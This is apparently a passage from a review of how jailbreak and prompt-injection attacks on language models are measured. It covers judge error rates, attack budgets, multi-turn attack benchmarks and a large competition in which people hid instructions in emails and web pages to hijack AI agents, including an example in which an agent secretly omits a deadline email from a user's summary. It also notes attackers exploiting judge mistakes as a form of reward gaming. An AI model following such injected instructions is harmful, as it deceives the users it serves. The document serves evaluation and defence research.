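Recorded attacks are also the natural way to check that an old weakness stays fixed. After fixing it, a developer can test every later version with the conversations that exploited it.

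### One name for different quantities

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are accurate.

Published comparisons often fail the first condition because researchers count attempts differently. One earlier study reported that its own method, which samples a model's replies under many settings, succeeded 89% of the time against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the gradient attack GCG. But the study drew 392 replies to each request for its own method and scored the most promising one, while it drew a single reply for GCG. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time.

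Chouldechova and colleagues measured how often repeating a request succeeds without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, and the researchers set the model's randomness far above normal, so the 83% may include garbled replies that the judge misclassified. Even so, a method that needs 50 tries should have to outperform sending the unchanged request 50 times.

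Some of those requests weren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of ten requests about political activities, one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were fine.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a similar experiment at an ordinary level of randomness. The researchers put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, and decided success in several ways:

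| How the researchers decided success | Asked once (%) | Asked 100 times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 0 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3 30B following a detailed scoring guide | 0 | 50 |
| Informal reading by a researcher | – | about 42 |

The 100% means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text containing words from the request. The informal reading had no fixed criteria, but its results largely matched the stricter judge's. These results suggest that a model that refused all 50 requests when asked once would give a harmful answer to nearly half if a user kept asking.

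The same study found that changing the budget could reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time with five separate searches, while DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, succeeded 32% of the time with one reply. When each could use at most five replies, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The rewriting attack then had one starting point instead of five, as well as far fewer replies, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

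### Five attacks under the same conditions

*MT-JailBench* is the most careful comparison of multi-turn attacks. It tested five published attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviors, using Qwen2.5 32B as the attacking model for all of them. Three of the attacks (Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door and ActorBreaker) plan their messages in advance and revise them when something goes wrong, unlike Crescendo and X-Teaming.

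In the generous setting, each attack followed its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target per behavior. In the limited setting, each attack had 10 exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Both settings capped a conversation at five turns, so the comparison measures the effect of retries, restarts and total exchanges, but not of longer conversations.

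The researchers first scored each attack with its own judge, then counted a success only if three judges agreed. These are the results against GPT-5:

| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge (%) | 10 exchanges, own judge (%) | 50 exchanges, three judges (%) | 10 exchanges, three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
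| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo rose from last place to second without improving, because the other attacks' scores fell much more. On GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, it rose from fourth place to first. Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last on GPT-5, almost entirely because of the judge. ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget because it relies on starting over with a new plan.

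All three judges were GPT-4o with different written instructions, so changing the instructions alone was enough to change a success rate from 71.1% to 12.0%. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate was less than half as high under Chain of Attack's judge as under its own. The researchers suspect that a judge written for one attack may fit that attack too closely.

The last column may not show the true ranking. Requiring the judges to agree can only lower a score, the three judges are the same model and so may share mistakes, and the ranking also depends on the budget. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran Crescendo's and X-Teaming's methods of writing messages up to 15 times on each behavior. Crescendo's method had most of its successes in the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved gradually and ended up about level, so a test that stopped early would have favored Crescendo's.

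Even with the same budget and judge, the choice of attack can change which target looks safer. In one comparison that gave each attack 20 exchanges, X-Teaming succeeded 32.7% of the time against GPT-5 and 3.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked much safer. Crescendo reversed that ranking, succeeding 25.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 30.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, X-Teaming succeeded 0.6% of the time and Crescendo 21.4%.

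### How often judges are wrong

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. The first contains 400 replies, including refusals. The second, from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, with explicit refusals removed to make the judging harder. People had labeled 73 of these replies as successful jailbreaks. Five of the six judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five.

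The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second. It counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first dataset and 3.9% in the second as successes. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, had the next-highest agreement with the human labels, at 89.5% and 93.0%.

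A judge can get many verdicts wrong and still report a nearly accurate success rate, because its errors can partly cancel. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of the second dataset, but only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes really were. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. It would therefore have reported a success rate of about 26%, close to the human figure of 22%.

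Each dataset came from the developers of one of the judges and may have favored that judge. JailMeter's developers reported 97.3% accuracy on their own dataset, but in Mu's comparison JailMeter scored below JADES, which reached 95.2% on the same dataset. Mu ran JailMeter on a different underlying model, so a judge's published accuracy may not hold with another model. JailMeter's developers labeled multi-turn attacks by the final reply alone, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well judges handle conversations in which the harmful material is spread over several replies.

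*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Four judges did little better than chance when compared with more than 6,600 human labels on replies from four open models. HarmBench's classifier had agreed with people 88.3% of the time on Mu's first dataset. Here it was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests, and at most 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model.

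The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the second one, people labeled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals and kept the false alarms. The judges were therefore near random at telling real successes from false alarms among suspicious replies, which are the replies an attack agent looks for. They may perform differently on the full range of a target's replies.

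A judge can also make two equally safe targets look different. If the true success rate is $p$, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both targets and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Suppose its TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16% on one target. The measured success rate is then 46%. If the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30% on the other target, the measured rate is 60%, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

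Judging errors can distort the results of multi-turn studies. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), which tests long attack conversations, the judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless results and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones. With that false-positive rate, a target that never failed would still show an attack success rate of nearly 10%.

### Attacks that exploit the judge's mistakes

More attempts give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a hypothetical judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attacks as successful. With 50 replies per behavior and independent errors, it would count about 39.5% of behaviors as broken even if none of the replies were harmful. With the same judge, a fixed test that scores one reply per dialogue would have a false-positive rate of 1%.

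Choosing the highest-scoring reply has a similar effect. In the same study, one attack that wasn't designed to fool a judge translated requests into languages that models handle poorly, translated the answers back, and kept the best-scoring one. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases by the refusal-phrase check, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the stricter judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers that the classifier's companion scorer picked were only the request translated back into English.

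When an attacker is trained on the judge's verdicts, its reward is the measured rate in the formula above. The attacker can raise this rate by finding more real failures (a higher $p$) or by steering the target toward replies that the judge tends to misread (a higher FPR), and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, EMBER's attacker learned to get apologies from models that hadn't really changed their answers.

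The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that this happens with jailbreaks too. As several attacks kept optimizing their prompts, people did not rate the replies as any more harmful. In one comparison, an attack that samples many randomly altered prompts had the highest reported success rate. After the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that were correct, that attack had the lowest. This correction may be too severe where a behavior has several positive verdicts, since the attack succeeds if any one of them is right.

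Judge errors can also weaken an attack. If the judge misses a real success, an attack agent may abandon an approach that was working.

One partial remedy is to score the final results with a different judge from the one that guided the attack. However, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviors on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more judges isn't enough. The paper recommends collecting several positive verdicts for each behavior instead of stopping at the first. People should also check a sample of the verdicts for each target and each attack.

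### When the attacker is the weak part

A low success rate may mean that the target is strong or that the attacker made little effort. Attack agents are usually language models with their own safety training, and they sometimes refuse the task. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) compares ways of dividing the work of criticizing a failed attack and writing the next one. In one comparison, the share of tasks refused rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. Performance also dropped in settings with few refusals, which is consistent with a model complying but making a poor effort. Refusals are easy to count, but a tester could mistake poor effort for a strong defense.

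An attacker model that is simply less capable has the same effect. *RedCodeAgent* (2025) ran the same attack agent on different base models against AI coding agents. With Llama 3.3 70B, 35.9% of the agent's tool calls failed because of formatting errors, and the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time. With GPT-4o, none of the calls failed, and the attack succeeded 74.1% of the time.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. New models will therefore tend to look safer on a benchmark that keeps the same attacker for years, even if a newer attacker could break them as easily as the old one broke earlier models. Replacing the attacker solves this problem, but the new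 scores can't be compared with the old ones unless testers run both attackers on some of the same targets.

More attempts don't always make up for a limited attacker. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests prompt injections against AI agents, the attacker had five attempts per scenario. When a target consistently refused every action that would change data, the attacker mostly reworded its earlier attempts. The researchers also kept only scenarios in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly failed. They accept that this inflates the success rates and rely on the ranking of the models instead. But Phang and colleagues found that choosing test items by one model's failures can change the ranking too.

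Technical faults can be mistaken for refusals. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four models tried to break into the same insecure system. An early draft reported that Claude Sonnet had refused 42% of the time. A later audit found that all of these apparent refusals were capacity failures in Anthropic's service, and that none of the four models had refused. A target known to be weak, like the one in this study, is a useful check on any attack agent, because if the agent can't break that target, its failure against a new defense is weak evidence that the defense works.

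### What a comparable report must state

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring and to report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds a detailed list of records to keep, including failed calls and retries. For multi-turn attacks, a report needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
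| Attacker | Model, version, instructions and training, with counts of refusals and failed calls |
| Access | Whether the attacker sees only replies, or also filter scores, model weights or a description of the defense |
| Budget | Turns, retries, restarts and total messages per behavior, plus any conversations used for training |
| Session memory | Whether the target still has failed attempts in its context, and whether the attacker does |
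| Judge | Model, instructions, threshold for success, which replies it scores, and error rates against human labels |
| Success over attempts | Share of behaviors broken after 1, 10 and 100 messages, next to the same curve for plain requests |
| Uncertainty | Number of behaviors, and the range of results over complete repeated runs |
| Harmless requests | Share of ordinary requests or tasks that the target still handles properly |

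Session memory appears in neither set of recommendations, though Jain and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far less often when the target remembered earlier attempts. Performance on harmless requests belongs in the report because a target can also get a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything.

Researchers often compare benchmark results without accounting for uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. With 159 behaviors and a measured success rate of 20%, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 points either way. An adaptive attacker adds variation between runs because it may take a different path each time, and sampling more replies within one run doesn't measure that variation. In the MT-JailBench comparison,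 Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget was cut. The smaller budget is unlikely to have helped, so the increase may just reflect variation between runs.

Two teams rarely choose the same test conditions, but complete logs make some later comparisons possible. If both teams save every message and reply in order, a third team can score all the conversations with one judge and count only the successes that came within the smaller of the two message limits. The comparison is approximate because an attacker told it has 10 messages may use them differently from one told it has 50.

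## Can a fixed benchmark be renewed?

A benchmark can send every target the same attacks and stay current if its developers periodically replace those attacks. Testers can compare targets within one version as easily as with any recorded set, and a developer who has trained on the last version gains less on the next one. Replacing the attacks has to take few enough resources to be repeated, and somebody has to choose the new ones.

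### Jailbreak Distillation

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, automated most of this work. They ran published attacks on 200 HarmBench behaviors, using four small open "development" models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B), to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. They then selected 500 prompts according to how many development models each one broke, and sent them unchanged to models not used to build the set. To renew the benchmark, they rerun the process with new attacks, new development models or just different random choices.

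The simplest selection rule tested takes the prompts that broke the most development models. A balanced rule goes through the behaviors in turn and selects prompts that break models not yet broken on that behavior. A combined rule picks the best prompt for each behavior, then fills the remaining places with the prompts that broke the most models.

Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark partly by its *effectiveness*, the average attack success rate over the evaluated models, and its *separability*, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Their main comparison covers ten models, which make 45 pairs:

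| Benchmark | Effectiveness (%) | Separability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4 | 75.6 |
| CoSafe (multi-turn) | 32.5 | 53.3 |
| New single-turn set, random selection | 53.1 | 86.7 |
| New single-turn set, most models broken | 81.8 | 71.1 |
| New single-turn set, balanced | 73.3 | 84.4 |
| New multi-turn set, random selection | 46.0 | 68.9 |
| New multi-turn set, most models broken | 77.5 | 71.1 |
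| New multi-turn set, combined | 78.1 | 80.0 |

Both single-turn sets came from the same pool, so selection alone raised the success rate from 53.1% to 81.8%. The random set was still better for comparing targets, separating 39 pairs of models instead of 32, because prompts that break nearly every model reveal little about how the models differ. On the multi-turn set, the combined rule improved both the success rate and the number of separable pairs.

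Zhang and colleagues also ran their most effective single-turn set on 13 held-out models, including larger, newer, medical and coding models. The set succeeded more than 60% of the time on every model, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

Unlike a replay of Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, the multi-turn set includes the development models' replies along with the attacker's messages, so a new target receives a complete history and the judge scores only the target's last answer. To test whether the stored replies favored attacks on the model that wrote them, Zhang and colleagues exchanged one attack's dialogues among the four development models and saw no notable difference. But in another attack, ActorAttack, they had turned off the part that revises questions during a conversation. Changing the target weakens dialogues less when they contain little adaptation, so the result may not apply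 to transcripts in which an attacker reacted to every reply.

The rankings were fairly stable from one version to the next. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the single-turn set without any of its original prompts, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.822, so 41 of the 45 model pairs kept their order. Removing the Llama models from development changed the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B by only 0.2 points. Phang and colleagues had found much less stable rankings when a single adversary model chose the questions, so using several development models probably helps. But the rebuilt sets still drew on the same attack methods, and a new kind of attack might reorder the models.

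Adding new attacks also takes most of the labor. Zhang and colleagues expect updates to need little human effort because attack developers release their code. But *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which describes a system for turning attack papers into working programs, reports that adding newly published attacks to a test suite is often still done by hand.

### MultiBreak

Song and colleagues used a similar cycle to build MultiBreak, but they also trained the models that write the attacks. They began with 2,201 dialogues filtered from older sets and 3,010 harmful aims, and fine-tuned three small open models to write more dialogues. Each round then went as follows:

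1. The writing models draft three dialogues, of two to six messages each, for every aim still in the pool.
2. Four open models answer the messages, and two judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, assess the answers. This gives eight verdicts per dialogue.
3. A dialogue enters the benchmark if at least six verdicts are successes. If there are between one and five, another model rewrites the dialogue and it goes through the test again. The researchers discard the rest, along with dialogues that have strayed from their aim.
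4. The writing models train on the accepted dialogues, and the aims of those dialogues leave the pool.

The result was 10,389 dialogues covering 2,665 distinct aims, more than six times as many aims as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. Song and colleagues compared it with four older sets on five models. These are the success rates on one try, with the best older set for each model and judge:

| Target | Llama Guard: best older set (%) | Llama Guard: MultiBreak (%) | GPT-4o-mini: best older set (%) | GPT-4o-mini: MultiBreak (%) |
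|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 29.3 | 83.3 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.7 | 81.1 | 42.6 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 | 68.2 | 51.2 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.2 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 80.4 |

MultiBreak led the best older set by 19 to 54 points when Llama Guard was the judge, but by only 2 to 12 points when GPT-4o-mini was. The best older set was Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks in all but two of these comparisons.

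Some of the models that Song and colleagues evaluated were related to the models that selected the dialogues. The selecting models came from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. Among the evaluated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B belong to two of those families, and the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's output. This overlap may have increased MultiBreak's lead, but it doesn't account for all of it. GPT-4.1-mini belongs to none of the four families, and MultiBreak's lead on it under Llama Guard was 35 points, compared with 19 on Llama 3.1 8B.

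A bigger concern is that the same two judges selected the dialogues and scored the final results. Llama Guard often flags harmless replies, so selecting on its verdicts will also have kept dialogues whose replies it tends to flag wrongly. When Song and colleagues scored the results again with two newer judges, an older dataset beat MultiBreak in four of the ten comparisons, by 1 to 5 points.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much selection raises the score. They had the trained writing models draft dialogues of two to six messages for 50 new harmful requests, apparently without the selection step. These dialogues succeeded between 15% and 21% of the time on the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen requests unlike those in the benchmark, which may have made the task harder. Even so, the 68% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B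 comes from attacks that had already beaten several similar models, so it is a poor estimate of how often a newly written attack of this kind would succeed.

Song and colleagues also ran the cycle against a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, and obtained 880 dialogues in three rounds. When these were tried on GPT-5, Llama Guard rated 32.4% as successful, against 8.7% for Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, the best of the older sets. By that measure, renewal found many failures that the old dialogues missed. But GPT-4o-mini rated 54.9% of the new dialogues as successful and 51.9% of the best older set, so the size of the improvement depends almost entirely on which judge is right.

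### The MLCommons benchmark

A renewed benchmark starts to go stale again as soon as developers can train on it. MLCommons, a consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems, therefore keeps its attacks secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) reports the first complete run of the consortium's method, on eight open models. The release covers only single messages, so its results don't measure resistance to multi-turn attacks, although the method could be extended to them.

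Maple and colleagues selected 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. They sent each request to the models in plain form, then sent versions transformed by known jailbreak techniques. If $U$ is the share of replies that the judge marks as unsafe, the *Resilience Gap* is

$$\mathrm{RG}=U_{\text{attack}}-U_{\text{plain}}=18.65\%-11.08\%=7.57\text{ points}$$

An attack success rate alone includes requests the model would have answered without the attack. The paired design separates these from failures the attack caused. For violent crimes, for example, 1.56% of replies to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 16.67% of replies under attack.

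The gap differed greatly between models. The three smaller ones, with at most 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the overall average implies a mean of about zero for the five larger ones.

MLCommons withholds the exact prompts, templates and code but lets authorized reviewers examine them. However, the plain requests come from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. A developer who trained on that set could lower the unsafe rate on plain requests, which would widen the gap between that rate and the rate under attack even if the model resisted attacks only as well as before. Maple and colleagues plan to use a private set of requests in version 1.1.

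Secrecy also limits which models they can test. They left out closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because running open models lets them control who keeps a copy of the prompts, and partly because terms of service may prohibit adversarial testing.

Even when a benchmark's prompts are secret, a developer who can run it as often as they like can fit a model to it by keeping whatever changes raise the score. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed unlimited runs among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users. They estimate, based on expert judgment, that refusing to run evaluations on demand makes this failure 70% less likely. They also acknowledge that this hinders research, since scientists learn how to improve a model partly by studying the individual prompts on which it fails.

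### Why three models did better under attack

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies to the attacks than to the plain requests. These models may be robust, but robustness would more naturally produce similar numbers of unsafe replies to both. Maple and colleagues offer several other explanations and can't yet tell them apart.

Attacks that mainly changed how a request was written or encoded led to unsafe replies 12% to 15% of the time, while those that placed it in a role-play or a structured format did so about a third of the time. The first rate may be lower because models sometimes failed to understand the request. A model that can't decode a request will give a harmless answer even if it isn't safe, and a more capable successor might decode the request and comply.

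The models may also have recognized the attack. A prompt in the familiar form of a jailbreak can trigger a refusal whatever it asks for, so a model could be more likely to refuse a request inside a known attack than the same request in plain words. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives evidence of this. When given harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. A model with this habit would do well on any benchmark built from known techniques, but the habit would give little protection against an attack in an unfamiliar form.

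Testers could check both explanations by applying the same attacks to harmless requests. A model that refuses these requests is reacting to their form, and one that gives an irrelevant answer probably didn't understand them. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

The judge is another possible cause, since it may miss harmful content in an encoded or oddly formatted reply. On 859 replies labeled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's replies as unsafe, and the measured averages were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labeled replies must have been much harder to judge than the typical reply, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the scores.

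The measured gap will be off if the judge's accuracy differs between plain and attacked prompts. If the judge wrongly flagged about 8% more of the safe replies under attack, that alone would produce the whole average gap. If it missed more of the harmful replies because they were disguised, the true gap would be larger than 7.57 points, and the three negative gaps might disappear.

### Comparing one version with the next

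The average gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions, so the fall doesn't mean that models became safer. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had a gap close to the old average, so much of the fall may come from adding large models with small or negative gaps.

Readers at least need to know which version of a benchmark produced a score. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for security flaws in code, computes an identifier from the exact contents of each release and attaches it to every score. Old scores remain valid for their own version but aren't directly comparable with scores from a new one.

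To put two versions on one scale, testers need something that appears in both. Educational testing has models for this, the simplest of which, applied to attacks, is

$$\Pr(\text{attack } j \text{ succeeds on target } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_j-r_i)}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the strength of the attack and $r_i$ the resistance of the target. Only the difference between them matters, so the results of one version leave the zero point of the scale undetermined. If the same attacks appear in both versions, testers can find the constant that brings their average strength into line:

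$$c=\operatorname{mean}\big(d_j^{\text{old}}-d_j^{\text{new}}\big),\qquad r_i^{\text{old}}=r_i^{\text{new}}+c$$

Shared attacks can link the old and new versions of a benchmark only if their strength hasn't changed relative to the other attacks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) shows how to look for such changes, using translated versions of ordinary benchmarks. The paper uses the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors to align the scales, then tests each remaining question for a further shift in difficulty. With attacks, the most likely cause of a shift is that developers have trained on the old ones. The shared attacks would then look weaker, and the newer targets would seem to have improved more than they have.

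Archived models make safer anchors, since an open model with fixed weights can't learn from a published attack. Suppose a group of archived models has an average resistance of 0.9 on the old version's scale and −0.3 on the new one. Adding 1.2 to every resistance measured on the new version converts it to the old scale. Testers must also keep the same judge and judge instructions, or rescore the old replies with the new judge.

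MLCommons already grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. Running the same reference model on every version of the test would link the versions, but only weakly, because any peculiarity of that model would affect all the grades. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) instead uses many models and fits a curve for each benchmark that relates its scores to a shared scale of ability. The basic method assumes that all benchmarks would rank the models in the same order, but an optional correction accounts for models that depart from that order on particular tasks.

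That assumption often fails for attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, for example, had different weak points. If a new version of the benchmark contained more misinformation requests, Fable 5 would fall in the ranking, and no adjustment of the scale could show which ranking was right.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. The comparison suits tests of current risk, whose mix of attacks should match what attackers do now. Checks for old weaknesses still need the old attacks, so it makes sense to keep both sets and report their results separately.

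### New attacks that still ignore the defense

Renewing a benchmark replaces leaked and outdated attacks, but the new ones are still not fitted to the target under test. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison of ten models included Llama 3 8B with RR, a defense from the human red-teaming experiment. The attacks selected on the development models succeeded against it only 7.0% of the time, by far the lowest rate of the ten. The red teamers had broken it on 51.7% of behaviors, though with far more effort on each one. Someone who saw only the renewed benchmark would have greatly overestimated the defense.

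MultiBreak has the same limitation. Its attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 62.1% without an added defense, 24.0% with the defense NBF-LLM and 18.1% with the defense X-Boundary. Song and colleagues didn't revise the dialogues after seeing these defenses refuse them, so the lower rates may reflect real robustness or a poor match between the attacks and the defense.

A benchmark team could add the defended model to its development set and select attacks that beat it. The score would then be more informative about that defense, but comparing it with the scores of models that the attacks weren't fitted to would no longer be fair. For this reason, Maple and colleagues bar testing any model that helped build the attacks. After the run, they found that one attack had broken this rule by using Qwen 2.5 7B to generate its prompts. They kept the model in the results with a warning that its gap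 may be too high, and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

*MobileJailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate phones, tries to both renew its tasks and adapt its attacks. Its attacker changes how it presents an attack after seeing what the agent did. The researchers turn the weaknesses the attacker finds into new tasks, which they check before adding them to the benchmark. The criteria for success stay fixed within each evaluation, so every agent must avoid the same harmful outcomes even though the agents face different attacks.

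## What do live attackers and recurring competitions add?

People can also write new test items against whatever model is current. Dynabench, a platform that researchers at Facebook launched in 2020, did this for ordinary language tasks such as answering questions about a passage. People wrote questions they expected the current model to get wrong, and others checked that its answers were wrong. The questions that fooled the model then helped train and test its successor, and people wrote new questions against that model. Each finished collection was still a fixed test, with the bias that Phang and colleagues found in questions written to defeat one model.

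In a live attack test, people or attack agents work on the target itself, and the score is how often they succeed.

### A competition to hijack agents

Gray Swan, which sells AI security tools and hosts public attack contests, ran a large contest in late 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI developers helped design it, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They hid instructions in the emails, code and web pages that AI agents read. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply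 gave the user no sign of it.

The participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, not counting exact duplicates, and 8,648 succeeded. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 240,000 attempts.) The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

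Successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Gray Swan's announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), concludes that more effort always produced more breaks. This doesn't necessarily mean participants kept finding new weaknesses, because they could reuse a working attack with small changes, and the organizers removed only exact copies. One person supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked safer.

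Participants also chose which models to attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts while Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000. To limit bias, the organizers hid the models' names and randomized which one each participant saw first. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the number of attackers did not clearly predict the success rate. Uneven effort therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between success rates of 0.5% and 8.5%. Small differences are harder to trust because a few skilled people strongly influenced the results and did not divide their time evenly among the models.

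The attackers had more information than most criminals would, because they saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause. The organizers also asked developers to turn off their filters, and most models ran without their reasoning mode. But the agent had only one turn after reading the injected text, so participants could adapt between attempts but not within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues leave escalating multi-turn attacks to future work.

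### Attacks that moved from strong models to weak ones

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same one-way transfer.

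Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a more basic weakness that most models share. The pattern could also come from the choice of scenarios, because Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only about a third of them, and those may be the ones in which any model is easy to hijack. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help distinguish the two explanations. The smaller replay by Jain and colleagues fits the pattern poorly. Attacks found against Claude Opus 4.6, their most resistant target, seldom worked on the other two models, though that result comes from just 12 attacks.

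If the pattern holds, a team that wants its recorded attacks to stay useful should collect them against the most resistant model available. Attacks collected against weak models may already be out of date for strong ones when they are published.

The ranking also changed when every model faced the same saved attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the competition, but on replay Qwen3 VL 235B failed 53% of the time, Amazon's Nova 1 Premier 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%.

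### Withheld attacks and later rounds

Gray Swan published the scenarios and the judging code but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on no closed model. The participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, while CAISI and its British counterpart received everything. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full set. By contrast, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), an earlier contest built around an email assistant, released all 208,095 unique submissions from its 839 participants.

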